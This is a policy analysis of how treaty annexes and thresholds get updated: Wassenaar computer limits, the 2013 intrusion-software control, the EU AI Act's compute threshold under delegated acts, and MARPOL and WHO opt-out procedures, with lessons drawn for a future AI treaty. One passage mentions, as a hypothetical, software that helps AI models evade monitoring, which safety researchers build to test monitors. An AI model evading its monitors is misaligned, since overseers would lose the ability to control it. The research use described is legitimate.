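Between 2005 and 2021 the members raised the limit 93-fold to keep up with the market, doubling it about every two and a half years. By 2021, commercial servers with 32 processors were approaching 29 WT, and banks and hospitals wanted them for their databases. The members chose 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth, as the Bureau explains in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The Bureau expected no change in the number of license applications, because the higher limit only kept pace with the hardware. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017), it had expected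 the same of the 2016 increase.

This is a good record for a body that needs 42 governments to agree, but the task was easier than revising an AI threshold would be. Every change raised the limit, which reduced exporters' paperwork and required no member to give up anything it still considered important. An AI threshold would more often have to be lowered, and each reduction would give some governments a reason to object.

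Replacing the formula also took much longer than raising the number. People had suggested alternatives since 1999, including counting a computer's processors or measuring the speed of its memory. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Agreement on a new formula took six years. The United States then had to convert other limits that depended on the old formula. For each limit, officials found a chip that scored about the same under the old formula, calculated its score under the new one, and rounded up. For example, a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. Drafters who expect to replace training compute with another metric could use the same method, with existing AI models in place of chips.

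The new formula misses most of what an AI chip does because it excludes calculations on short numbers, which AI training mostly relies on. The old formula included these calculations, which ordinary processors had become good at, and the Americans wanted them out because they could overstate a machine's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The 2005 decision was reasonable for the computers of the time, but changing the limit alone could not have fixed the formula's later weakness. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, it wrote its own measure.

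### Four years to repair a rule on hacking tools

In December 2013 the plenary added controls on products connected with "intrusion software". The term covers software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's defenses in order to extract data or change how a program runs. The members wanted to make it harder to sell surveillance tools, such as the commercial spyware FinFisher, to governments that might use them against their critics.

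The new entries covered the systems that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Their wording also described ordinary security research. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the code and an explanation to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is abroad, sending the explanation could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Just Security noted how hard it would be for governments to write rules that covered FinFisher but not information about vulnerabilities or programs that update themselves.

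The problem became obvious when the United States tried to adopt the controls. It had left them out of its main update in August 2014, intending to publish a separate rule the following month, but it did not propose one until May 2015. So many companies and researchers objected that the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to try to have the controls removed from the Wassenaar list.

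That December, however, the American negotiators could not persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower wording, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. An article in The Hill by a participant in the talks reported that all of them had already put the controls into their national rules. They would have had to change their regulations again to solve a problem that the United States had discovered late.

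In December 2017, the members agreed to narrow the controls. CyberScoop reported that the change exempted researchers who disclose vulnerabilities and teams that respond to attacks. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* explains that the United States had wanted the controls deleted, but they remain on the list in this narrower form. The United States put its own version into effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, even the narrower version was so complex that the Bureau had to publish extensive answers to exporters' questions.

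A consensus rule makes it hard to remove anything already on the list, including mistakes. The United States could have blocked the entry in 2013, but once it had agreed, it needed every other member's consent to undo the entry. The country avoided most of the damage only because the list was not binding. Under a binding treaty, American researchers would have had to work under the faulty rule for four years unless their government broke the treaty.

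An AI annex could easily contain a similar mistake. Suppose it restricted software that helps an AI model evade monitoring. Safety researchers build such software to test their monitors, and they share it with colleagues in other countries. The annex would need a quick way to exempt these researchers.

One solution is to let each new entry expire after two years unless the parties renew it, but under consensus any one state could then end an effective control by refusing to renew it. It would be safer to let the technical body suspend a faulty entry for a few months while the parties negotiate better wording, as long as the parties can overrule the body.

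Wassenaar members routinely correct smaller mistakes, though some last a long time. The members had controlled certain seals and gaskets because they thought the fluorine in them gave unusual resistance to heat and chemicals. Testing showed otherwise, and the plenary removed them in 2015 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). In 2021 the members dropped a control, unchanged since 1996, on technical data for four manufacturing processes, because companies now used the processes to make cars and golf clubs. Nobody objected to either removal, but nothing had forced the members to review these entries sooner. Drafters could require the technical body to review every entry on a fixed schedule.

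### Russia's veto and the parallel lists

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many other members restricted technology exports to Russia, which then had little reason to help them tighten the common lists. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, part of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, reports that Russia blocked consensus on several additions. The other members cannot easily exclude Russia, because that decision also requires consensus.

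Some updates have passed despite the veto. According to NTI, the members adopted new controls on technology for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion in 2022, but failed to agree on some of the technologies that many of them cared about most, including quantum computers.

Governments responded by adding the blocked items to their own national lists. Spain did so in 2023, the United Kingdom in April 2024, and the United States and Japan that September. Several of these lists set the same threshold for quantum computers, 34 qubits (the basic units of such a machine) with a low error rate. The number is so specific that the governments most likely copied it from a text they had already negotiated in Vienna.

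The American version also gave other countries a reason to join, because it waived the license requirement for exports of an item to countries that had adopted equivalent controls on it. A government that copied the list therefore made trade with the United States easier for its own companies. An AI agreement could offer a similar incentive by letting states that adopt an updated threshold buy chips with less paperwork.

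This approach leaves gaps between national lists, which were a particular problem in the EU. Goods move freely within the single market, so a company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that didn't, and export it from there. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* reported in May 2024 that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, had warned about these gaps. The European Commission addressed the problem in September 2025 by adding blocked items to the EU's common list.

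The members have sometimes agreed to adopt a control that one of them first imposed alone. Before 2014 the United States had its own temporary control on some software and technology for fly-by-wire systems, which steer an aircraft electronically. It extended the control in August 2014 while it negotiated with the other members, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) records. That December the plenary agreed to control such technology, and the United States later removed its temporary entries. The members could likewise agree to control the items that Russia is blocking, but only if Russia drops its objections.

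In a larger group, more governments can also object. If each member independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would pass 51% of the time among the 33 founders and 43% of the time among today's 42 members. Real objections are not independent, and a single hostile member matters far more than nine additional friendly ones. Still, the calculation suggests why a treaty open to every country should not require consensus to update its annexes.

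The plenary of 3–4 December 2025 made modest changes to the lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the members updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems that no longer had military significance. The statement does not mention quantum computers or the Russian veto. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, on the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, and no results were public by 5 December.

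### Whether an AI agreement should copy it

The main advantage of the Wassenaar model is that governments find it easy to accept. A member that dislikes a change can block it, or accept it and then take years to put it into effect, and no other government can compel it to act. Russia and Ukraine have both remained members throughout the war, and so has the United States under an administration that rejects global governance of AI.

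States outside the group can use the lists too. Molnár calls them a public good, and the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. An AI list could spread the same way among countries that would never sign a binding treaty, and China might be more willing to copy a list it had helped write.

These advantages matter less when the subject is catastrophic risk. If one country fails to control exports of a laser, a buyer may obtain a few lasers, but if a country with a large AI industry ignores a limit on training, its developers can build the system that the limit was meant to prevent. That country would also be the most likely to use its veto.

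Parallel lists would not solve this problem. They worked after 2022 because the governments that adopted them also controlled much of the supply and wanted to restrict what other countries could buy. The United States can do the same with AI chips, even on its own. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) announced new restrictions on exports of advanced chips to foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licenses, with an exception for American companies, for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

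But a training limit has to restrict the countries that agree to it. If the United States or China vetoed a lower threshold, the other parties could still adopt it in their own laws, but those laws would not limit training runs in the country that objected. A threshold that both countries must obey therefore needs a binding rule and a way to make decisions even when one of them objects.

A non-binding list would be more useful for the material beneath the threshold, such as common definitions and methods for testing models. Governments often want the same technical text for these because it saves them work, and a government that adopts it late does less harm. The experts could start drafting the list before any treaty exists. If negotiators later agreed on a binding annex, they could use methods that several countries had already tried.

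## Delegating updates to the European Commission under a legislative veto

In September 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, put items that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement on the EU's own export control list. The new list took effect in all 27 member states 68 days later, although no national parliament had voted on it. The Commission used a delegated act, a rule that it makes under a power contained in an EU law. Either of two institutions can veto such an act. One is the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the other is the Council of the EU, in which the member governments vote. (The Council of the EU is unrelated to the Council of Europe, which drew up the AI convention.)

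The Commission has the same kind of power over the compute threshold in the AI Act. This is the closest rule now in force to what an AI treaty would need, because one body can change the threshold for 27 states without any of them ratifying the change. As of 5 December 2026, the Commission was not known to have used this power.

### The power and the veto in Article 290

An ordinary EU law needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) allows such a law to give the Commission the power to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of it. The law must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, so a general permission to keep the law up to date would not be enough.

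The law may also attach two conditions, and usually attaches both. Either Parliament or the Council can revoke the power altogether, and a delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within a set period. The majorities required to revoke or object are high. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so a member who stays away in effect supports the Commission. The Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Passing an ordinary law proposed by the Commission takes only 15 governments with the same share of the population. Thirteen governments can therefore block such a law but not a delegated act.

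Parliament used the veto in September 2016 to reject rules on information sheets for investors, by 602 votes to 4, and the Council used it in July 2019 to reject rules on communication between cars. In July 2022, an attempt in Parliament to veto an act that classified some gas and nuclear power as green investments failed, with 278 of the 353 votes it needed. Austria then challenged the act in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in September 2025.

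### What the legislature has to decide itself

Article 290 does not define an "essential" element. The leading case on the question is *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (C-355/10, 2012), which concerned rules for sea patrols coordinated by the EU's border agency, Frontex. The Council added them in April 2010, treating the rules as a mere supplement to the Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on crossing the borders of Europe's passport-free area. Parliament sued, and the Commission sided with the Council. The Court of Justice of the EU annulled the rules.

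The rules allowed border guards to stop, board, search and seize ships, and gave priority to landing the people on board in the non-EU country they had sailed from. The Court held that giving border guards such powers "entails political choices", as quoted by Migrants at Sea, a blog that followed the case. The legislature had to weigh the conflicting interests involved. The powers could also interfere so seriously with fundamental rights that the legislature had to take part in the decision. The Court added that judges can review what counts as essential, so the institutions can't settle the matter by calling a rule technical.

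The Council had acted under a kind of power that predates Article 290, but the distinction between essential and non-essential elements is the same. Three weeks after the judgment, the Council's lawyers sent the member states' ambassadors a note on it, *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (Council of the European Union, 2012).

The test is loose, since choosing almost any legal threshold involves some political choice. Still, by the Court's reasoning, an executive body could change how much training compute triggers an inspection but could not let inspectors seize a developer's chips, because that would be a power to use force. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention made a similar distinction when they kept challenge inspections out of their fast-track procedure.

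The Court also kept the annulled rules in effect until new ones could replace them, so that the patrols would not be left without rules. A tribunal under an AI treaty might need the same power. Otherwise, a successful challenge to the procedure governments used to lower a threshold would immediately restore the old one, even if everyone agreed it was too high.

### The threshold in the AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training compute passes the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can also put a model into the class by its own decision.

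Different parts of this scheme have different rules for change.

| Part of the scheme | Where it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of systemic risk | Article 3 | Parliament and the Council, by a new law |
| Developers' extra duties | Article 55 | Parliament and the Council, by a new law |
| Compute threshold | Article 51 | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Benchmarks and indicators of capability | Added under Article 51 | The Commission, by delegated act |
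| Criteria for classifying a single model | Annex XIII | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Details of how to count compute | Commission guidelines | The Commission alone |

Like the Montreal Protocol's limits, the threshold is in the main text but has its own amendment rule. The Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission considers when it classifies a model individually: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model on the outputs of a much larger one, and the result is as capable as the best models available, the presumption doesn't apply. The Commission can still classify the model as a systemic risk,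 either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Parliament and the Council can't veto this decision, because it concerns one model and isn't a general rule. This power reduces the harm from an outdated threshold, much as the catch-all in the Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the harm from an outdated list, but the Commission can use it only on models it knows about.

Parliament and the Council evidently regarded the threshold as non-essential, and a court would probably agree about a change from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A change to 10³⁰ would be different, because no known training run comes near that figure. The presumption would apply to nobody, and the Commission would have removed a central part of the law without a vote. The Act sets no numerical limit on how far the Commission may move the threshold, so the only protections are the veto, the reference to the state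 of the art, and the Court.

The Commission's power over the metric is narrower. It may amend the threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, so it could probably adopt a measure such as perplexity as further evidence of a model's capabilities. Whether the Commission could replace the compute presumption with another metric is much less clear.

The Commission has more power over the counting rule than it appears to. The Act's articles define a floating-point operation but don't specify exactly which operations count toward the total. The Commission filled in those details in guidelines it published in July 2025. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Court could reject the Commission's reading, but in practice developers use them to work out whether they are above the threshold. The Commission can rewrite them without giving Parliament or the Council three months to object.

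Article 51 also has a different purpose from a treaty on catastrophic risk, which matters for anyone who wants to copy it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models improve. The treaty would define the danger in absolute terms, so its threshold would have to fall as dangerous abilities came to need less compute. The same evidence of technical progress can therefore justify raising one threshold and lowering the other.

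### Three months to object

Article 97 of the Act sets the time limits. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, restates them without changing those that apply to the threshold.

Suppose the Commission adopts an act on 1 March 2027 that raises the threshold to 10²⁶, and notifies Parliament and the Council the same day. They have until 1 June to object. Either can extend the period by three months, to 1 September. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

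After that, the new threshold is hard to reverse. Parliament could revoke the Commission's power in October, but a revocation doesn't affect acts already in force, so the threshold would stay at 10²⁶. To restore 10²⁵, Parliament and the Council would need an ordinary law, which only the Commission can propose. Revoking the power would also stop the Commission from correcting the mistake with another delegated act, which would be the quickest way.

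The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on it at least nine months before the period ends, by about the start of November 2028. Parliament or the Council can then oppose its renewal until about the start of May 2029. If neither does, the power continues for another five years. Tacit acceptance thus applies to the power as well as to each act made under it, giving the legislature a regular occasion to reconsider.

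### A power the Commission has not used

The Commission has been considering a new threshold since at least the summer of 2025. That July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and industry lobbyists had asked for 10²⁶. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and wanted developers to have a way to rebut the presumption.

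The Commission also had technical advice. Its Joint Research Centre, an in-house science service, coordinated a group of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), they produced six reports on how to classify general-purpose models, and their work informed the guidelines. One of the reports, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with the threshold. It stresses that thresholds have to change to remain effective, and proposes regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the evidence in between. The report was written by external experts and carries the usual notice that it may not reflect the Commission's position, so its proposals do not commit the Commission.

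In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. No draft or final act was publicly known by 5 December.

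The legislature had meanwhile amended dozens of other provisions of the Act in under eight months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, but did not change Article 51 or Annex XIII. The Commission had reportedly preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider package. The delegated procedure, which was meant to be faster, had produced no new threshold in sixteen months.

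One reason for the delay is probably that Article 51 has no deadline. The Commission has to act "when necessary", and it decides when that is. Lawmakers were stricter in the Omnibus, which requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 to deal with overlaps between the AI Act and certain product safety laws, and sets a date of 2 August 2028 for delegated acts on AI in machinery.

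A court can also enforce a deadline. An EU law on pesticides and disinfectants required the Commission to adopt criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones by 13 December 2013. Sweden sued when the Commission missed the deadline, and in December 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Even then, the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017. A government that sued over the AI threshold would have a much weaker case, because it would first have to prove that an update was necessary.

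The delay has probably done little harm so far. When a threshold is too low, the law covers more models than it needs to, which mostly means extra work for developers and officials. A stable threshold also has some value because companies can plan around it. But if a treaty's threshold needed to fall, the same delay would leave dangerous models outside the rules. A veto wouldn't help, because it only lets governments block updates, not require them.

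### The export control list of 2025

The Commission uses the same kind of power for export controls. Regulation 2021/821 requires a license to export any item listed in its Annex I, and Article 17 lets the Commission amend that list by delegated act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Update of EU dual-use products and technologies list* (2025), the Commission normally does so at least once a year, mostly to copy in changes that the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups have already agreed.

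The 2025 update went further by including items on which those groups had failed to reach unanimity but which the EU's member states had endorsed, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The additions included quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment.

| Date | Step | Days since the Wassenaar list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | Date of the new Wassenaar list | 0 |
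| 8 September 2025 | The Commission adopts the delegated act | 277 |
| About 8 November 2025 | The two-month objection period ends | 338 |
| 14 November 2025 | The EU publishes the act | 344 |
| 15 November 2025 | The act enters into force | 345 |

The act took effect, which means that neither Parliament nor the Council objected. A single government could not have blocked it, because a Council objection requires the support of 20 governments. The governments had already endorsed the extra items, which probably explains why the two months for objecting passed without an objection.

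Most of the delay came before the veto period began. The Commission took nine months to turn the Wassenaar list into a delegated act, more than four times as long as Parliament and the Council had to object. Some changes took even longer. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) traces part of the update to a missile technology list dated 14 March 2024, twenty months before the EU rules took effect. Similarly, the Commission adopted the previous year's update on 5 September 2024 to reflect decisions from 2023 (European Commission, *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*, 2024), and it took effect on 8 November. Shortening an AI treaty's objection period from three months to one would save little time if its technical body needed nine months to prepare each proposal.

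The Commission may also have lacked the power to add the blocked items. Under Article 17, it is to amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export control groups. A company that needed a license for a quantum computer could argue that no such commitment existed, because Russia had prevented the group from making one. The Commission evidently considered the member states' own agreement sufficient. That is a reasonable reading, but no court is known to have ruled on it. Drafters can avoid the problem by not tying the technical body's power to decisions that another organization makes by consensus.

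The Commission updates an export list of thousands of technical items every autumn but has left a single number in the AI Act unchanged. The export list is easier to update because officials usually start from a text that experts have already negotiated and governments have mostly agreed to, and exporters expect a new version each year. For the AI threshold, the Commission has to choose the number itself, and every choice helps some companies and burdens others. Regular reviews, which Erben and colleagues suggest, would at least make updating the threshold more like updating the export list.

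### A legislature and a court that an AI treaty would lack

EU governments tolerate delegated acts because they had already accepted much more. They let a majority in the Council outvote them on most subjects, their citizens elect a common parliament, and their national courts apply the rulings of the Court of Justice. A delegated regulation also applies directly to companies in every member state, so there is no gap like the eight months between the date the Novichok listing bound Canada and the date in Canada's own records. If a government refuses to apply EU law, the Commission can take it to the Court, which can impose fines.

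The parties to an AI treaty would have none of this when it entered into force, and the lack of a court would matter most for the essential-elements rule. According to EUR-Lex, the Court of Justice can annul many kinds of EU legal act, and the case about sea patrols shows that it will do so when an institution takes a decision that belongs to the legislature. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and they would be unlikely to let another tribunal decide which parts of an AI treaty are essential. Instead of the word "essential", the treaty would have to use a list of provisions the technical body may not change and numerical limits that any government can check for itself.

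The treaty's parties would also have no common parliament. A conference of the parties could take the Council's role, but then only governments would hold the veto, and a national legislature that disliked a new threshold could only put pressure on its own government. The arrangement would lose some of what makes delegated acts acceptable in Europe, because members of the European Parliament can vote against an act that their own governments support.

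The EU's voting rule would also be a problem. In a treaty with 40 parties, the Council's 72% requirement would mean that 29 governments had to object to block a change. Twelve governments could then impose a new threshold on the other 28, even if those included the United States and China, which would be unlikely to ratify a treaty on those terms. If each of the two could veto a change alone, the arrangement would be close to the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

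Even that draft, which sets no deadline for a veto, could use the time limits in Article 97. The American and Chinese governments would then each have three months to object, or six if either asked for more time. If neither objected in that time, the threshold would stand until someone changed it through the same procedure.

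## Letting states opt out of new shipping and health rules

A government that fails to block a fast-track revision under the Montreal Protocol or the Chemical Weapons Convention must either accept the change or leave the treaty. The main treaty on pollution from ships and the World Health Organization's health regulations let a government reject a change for itself and stay bound by everything else.

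In July 2025 the United States rejected major amendments to the health regulations, and in October it helped stop a price on ships' emissions before other states could adopt it. The shipping dispute was partly about tacit acceptance itself, because some governments wanted to exempt this change from it.

### How MARPOL annexes change

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, dates from 1973. Its annexes contain the rules on oil, garbage, exhaust gases and other pollution. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency in London, runs the treaty, and the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopts changes to the annexes. Article 16, reprinted in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*, sets out the procedure:

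1. The IMO circulates a proposed change at least six months before the committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts the change by two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The change fails if a third of them do so, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ships' size).
4. If neither happens, the change takes effect six months later.
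5. Until then, any party may declare that it does not accept the change, or that it must first give its express approval. The change does not bind that party.

The last three steps produce the minimum wait between adoption and entry into force:

10 months (objections) + 6 months (notice) = 16 months

A change takes at least 22 months from proposal to entry into force, including the six months of circulation. That is about ten weeks longer than the Novichok listing took.

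The IMO adopted tacit acceptance because too few governments had formally accepted changes to an older treaty on safety at sea. Its members agreed on several sets of amendments to that treaty between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect. Under the newer rule, most changes attract little attention. IMO's *MEPC 278(70)*, a 2016 resolution on reporting ships' fuel use, set 1 September 2017 as the acceptance date and 1 March 2018 as the date it would enter into force. An earlier change to the garbage annex drew no objections and took effect on 1 August 2005, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*.

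The tonnage test gives some small countries a lot of power. Shipowners can register their vessels almost anywhere, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40% of the world's tonnage. With one or two other large registries, they could block any change. A test based on computing power would have the same flaw as the Montreal Protocol's old consumption-weighted vote and would probably give the United States a veto.

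Article 16 also allows the committee to choose explicit acceptance when it adopts a change. Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's tonnage, must then formally accept the change, and it binds only those that do. The article does not specify what majority the committee needs to make this choice. A change must relate to the substance of the annex it amends, and a new annex always needs explicit acceptance.

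An opt-out gives a shipping nation only limited protection from a new rule. Article 5 of MARPOL bars parties from treating ships from non-parties more favorably than their own, and a state that declines a change counts as a non-party for that change. Its ships can therefore still face the new rule in the ports of every state that accepted it. A government that dislikes an expensive rule has good reason to prevent its adoption instead of opting out.

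### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework was meant to achieve this by combining a global fuel standard with a price on emissions, in a new chapter of Annex VI, which covers air pollution (IMO, 2025). Ships would have had to meet two sets of targets that tightened from 2028 to 2035. The text proposed a charge of $380 for each tonne of carbon dioxide by which a ship missed the easier target, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026). The revenue would have gone into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

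The committee approved the draft in April 2025 with the support of 63 states. That vote only sent the text to a special session in October for adoption. But many states abstained and the United States did not attend, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). BIMCO is a large association of shipowners, who generally want to know early when a rule will start.

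The United States campaigned against the framework all summer. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that the United States threatened tariffs and port charges. The day before the expected vote, President Trump attacked the framework as a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". His administration argued that it would raise prices for consumers and hurt the American merchant fleet, and objected to a UN body collecting and spending the money. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia also opposed the framework. Several governments also raised the legal objection that MARPOL was never meant for raising money. The IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use it that way if they chose.

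China, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the EU supported adoption, although Cyprus, Greece and Malta threatened to break with the EU's position. Supporters wanted one global rule instead of differing national and regional charges. Shipowners' groups added that nobody would invest billions in new fuels without knowing what the rules would be. Some island states had asked for a flat levy on all emissions and backed the framework reluctantly. Vanuatu's climate minister said the framework lacked ambition but was a significant step.

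### The attempt to switch off tacit acceptance

At the October session, some states proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the framework. Many others supported the idea, while some insisted that the IMO follow its usual practice of tacit acceptance. BIMCO calls this question crucial to understanding what happened. Annex VI has just over 100 parties. Under tacit acceptance, about 35 of them would have had to object to stop the framework after its adoption. Under explicit acceptance, about 70 would have had to formally accept it, so a government that did nothing would have counted against it.

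The switch to explicit acceptance would also have disrupted the framework's timetable. The text contained fixed dates, based on the assumption that the framework would take effect in 2027 and that ships would start monitoring their emissions on 1 January 2028. Explicit acceptance has no deadline, so the start dates for some requirements could have passed before the framework was in force. BIMCO could not rule out that those requirements would then apply retroactively.

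The committee never voted on the proposal. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed on 17 October by 57 votes to 49. Delaying the framework needed only a simple majority, but adopting it needed two-thirds. If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, 71 would have had to vote in favour, so the 49 that opposed delay would have needed 22 of the other 57. They might have won over some of them, because many of the 57 had not declared a position and may have wanted more time or less pressure from Washington.

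The same package contained three uncontroversial changes to Annex VI, including new limits on air pollution in the Northeast Atlantic, and the adjournment delayed them too. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments. The committee adopted the Northeast Atlantic measures the following spring, at a session that made little progress on the framework, as Clean Shipping International's *MEPC NOW “BACK ON TRACK” SAYS IMO SECRETARY GENERAL* reports. As with Russia's package of five chemicals at the OPCW, deciding each item separately would have avoided the problem.

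At that spring session, nearly 100 delegations gave their views on the framework, and the committee set up a working group to narrow their differences (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). The group finished on 27 November 2026 without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke still backed the original design, according to a University College London summary quoted in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). A minority, mainly oil producers, opposed it.

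The legal objection had meanwhile grown. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations now argued that Annex VI does not cover mandatory contributions of any kind. If they are right, states would have to put the charge in a new annex or a new treaty, and either would need explicit acceptance. Opponents had sought that requirement in 2025, and would then get it without a vote on the acceptance procedure.

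The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not reconvene the special session. It agreed instead on an outline for a new text, which governments will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would now enter into force in 2029, with the first compliance period starting in 2030. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained the lack of a vote by saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification. The concern is reasonable because governments have to enforce the rules on their own ships and in their own ports.

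The new outline is weaker than the old text. It replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that would split at an unspecified later date, and it leaves the numbers undecided. It also contains an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq that companies could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), companies that missed their targets could even profit from those investments. Tonga complained that the outline only postponed the main disputes, and Tuvalu's foreign minister said his country was willing to pursue the matter elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

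Supporters of the original framework think the delay is harmful. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) points out that each year shipowners order more vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind 197 parties, require states to detect and report disease outbreaks and to limit their spread. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the first version in 1951 and the current one in 2005. A state does not have to ratify the regulations or their amendments, because the WHO's constitution makes such regulations binding on every member that does not reject them in time.

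Governments must receive the text of an amendment at least four months before the World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting of member states. Once the Assembly adopts it, the WHO's director-general notifies all parties. Each party then has ten months to reject it or make a reservation, which excludes or modifies part of it. Two months after that deadline, the amendment takes effect for everyone else. A late rejection has no effect, but a state can withdraw its rejection at any time.

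| | MARPOL annexes | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object | At least 10 months | 10 months |
| Shortest time from adoption to effect | 16 months | 12 months from the director-general's notice |
| Objections that stop the change for everyone | A third of the parties, or half of world tonnage | None |
| Opting out of part of a change | No separate procedure | Yes, by reservation |
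| Extra time to change domestic law | No separate procedure | Up to 12 months, on request |

The first amendment to the 2005 text passed easily in 2014, when the Assembly agreed that a yellow fever vaccination would be valid for life. The change took effect for every party in July 2016.

The next amendment, in 2022, shortened the deadlines. Until then, states had 18 months to reject an amendment, and it took effect after 24. Although this change concerned only procedure, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected it, so the longer deadlines still apply to them.

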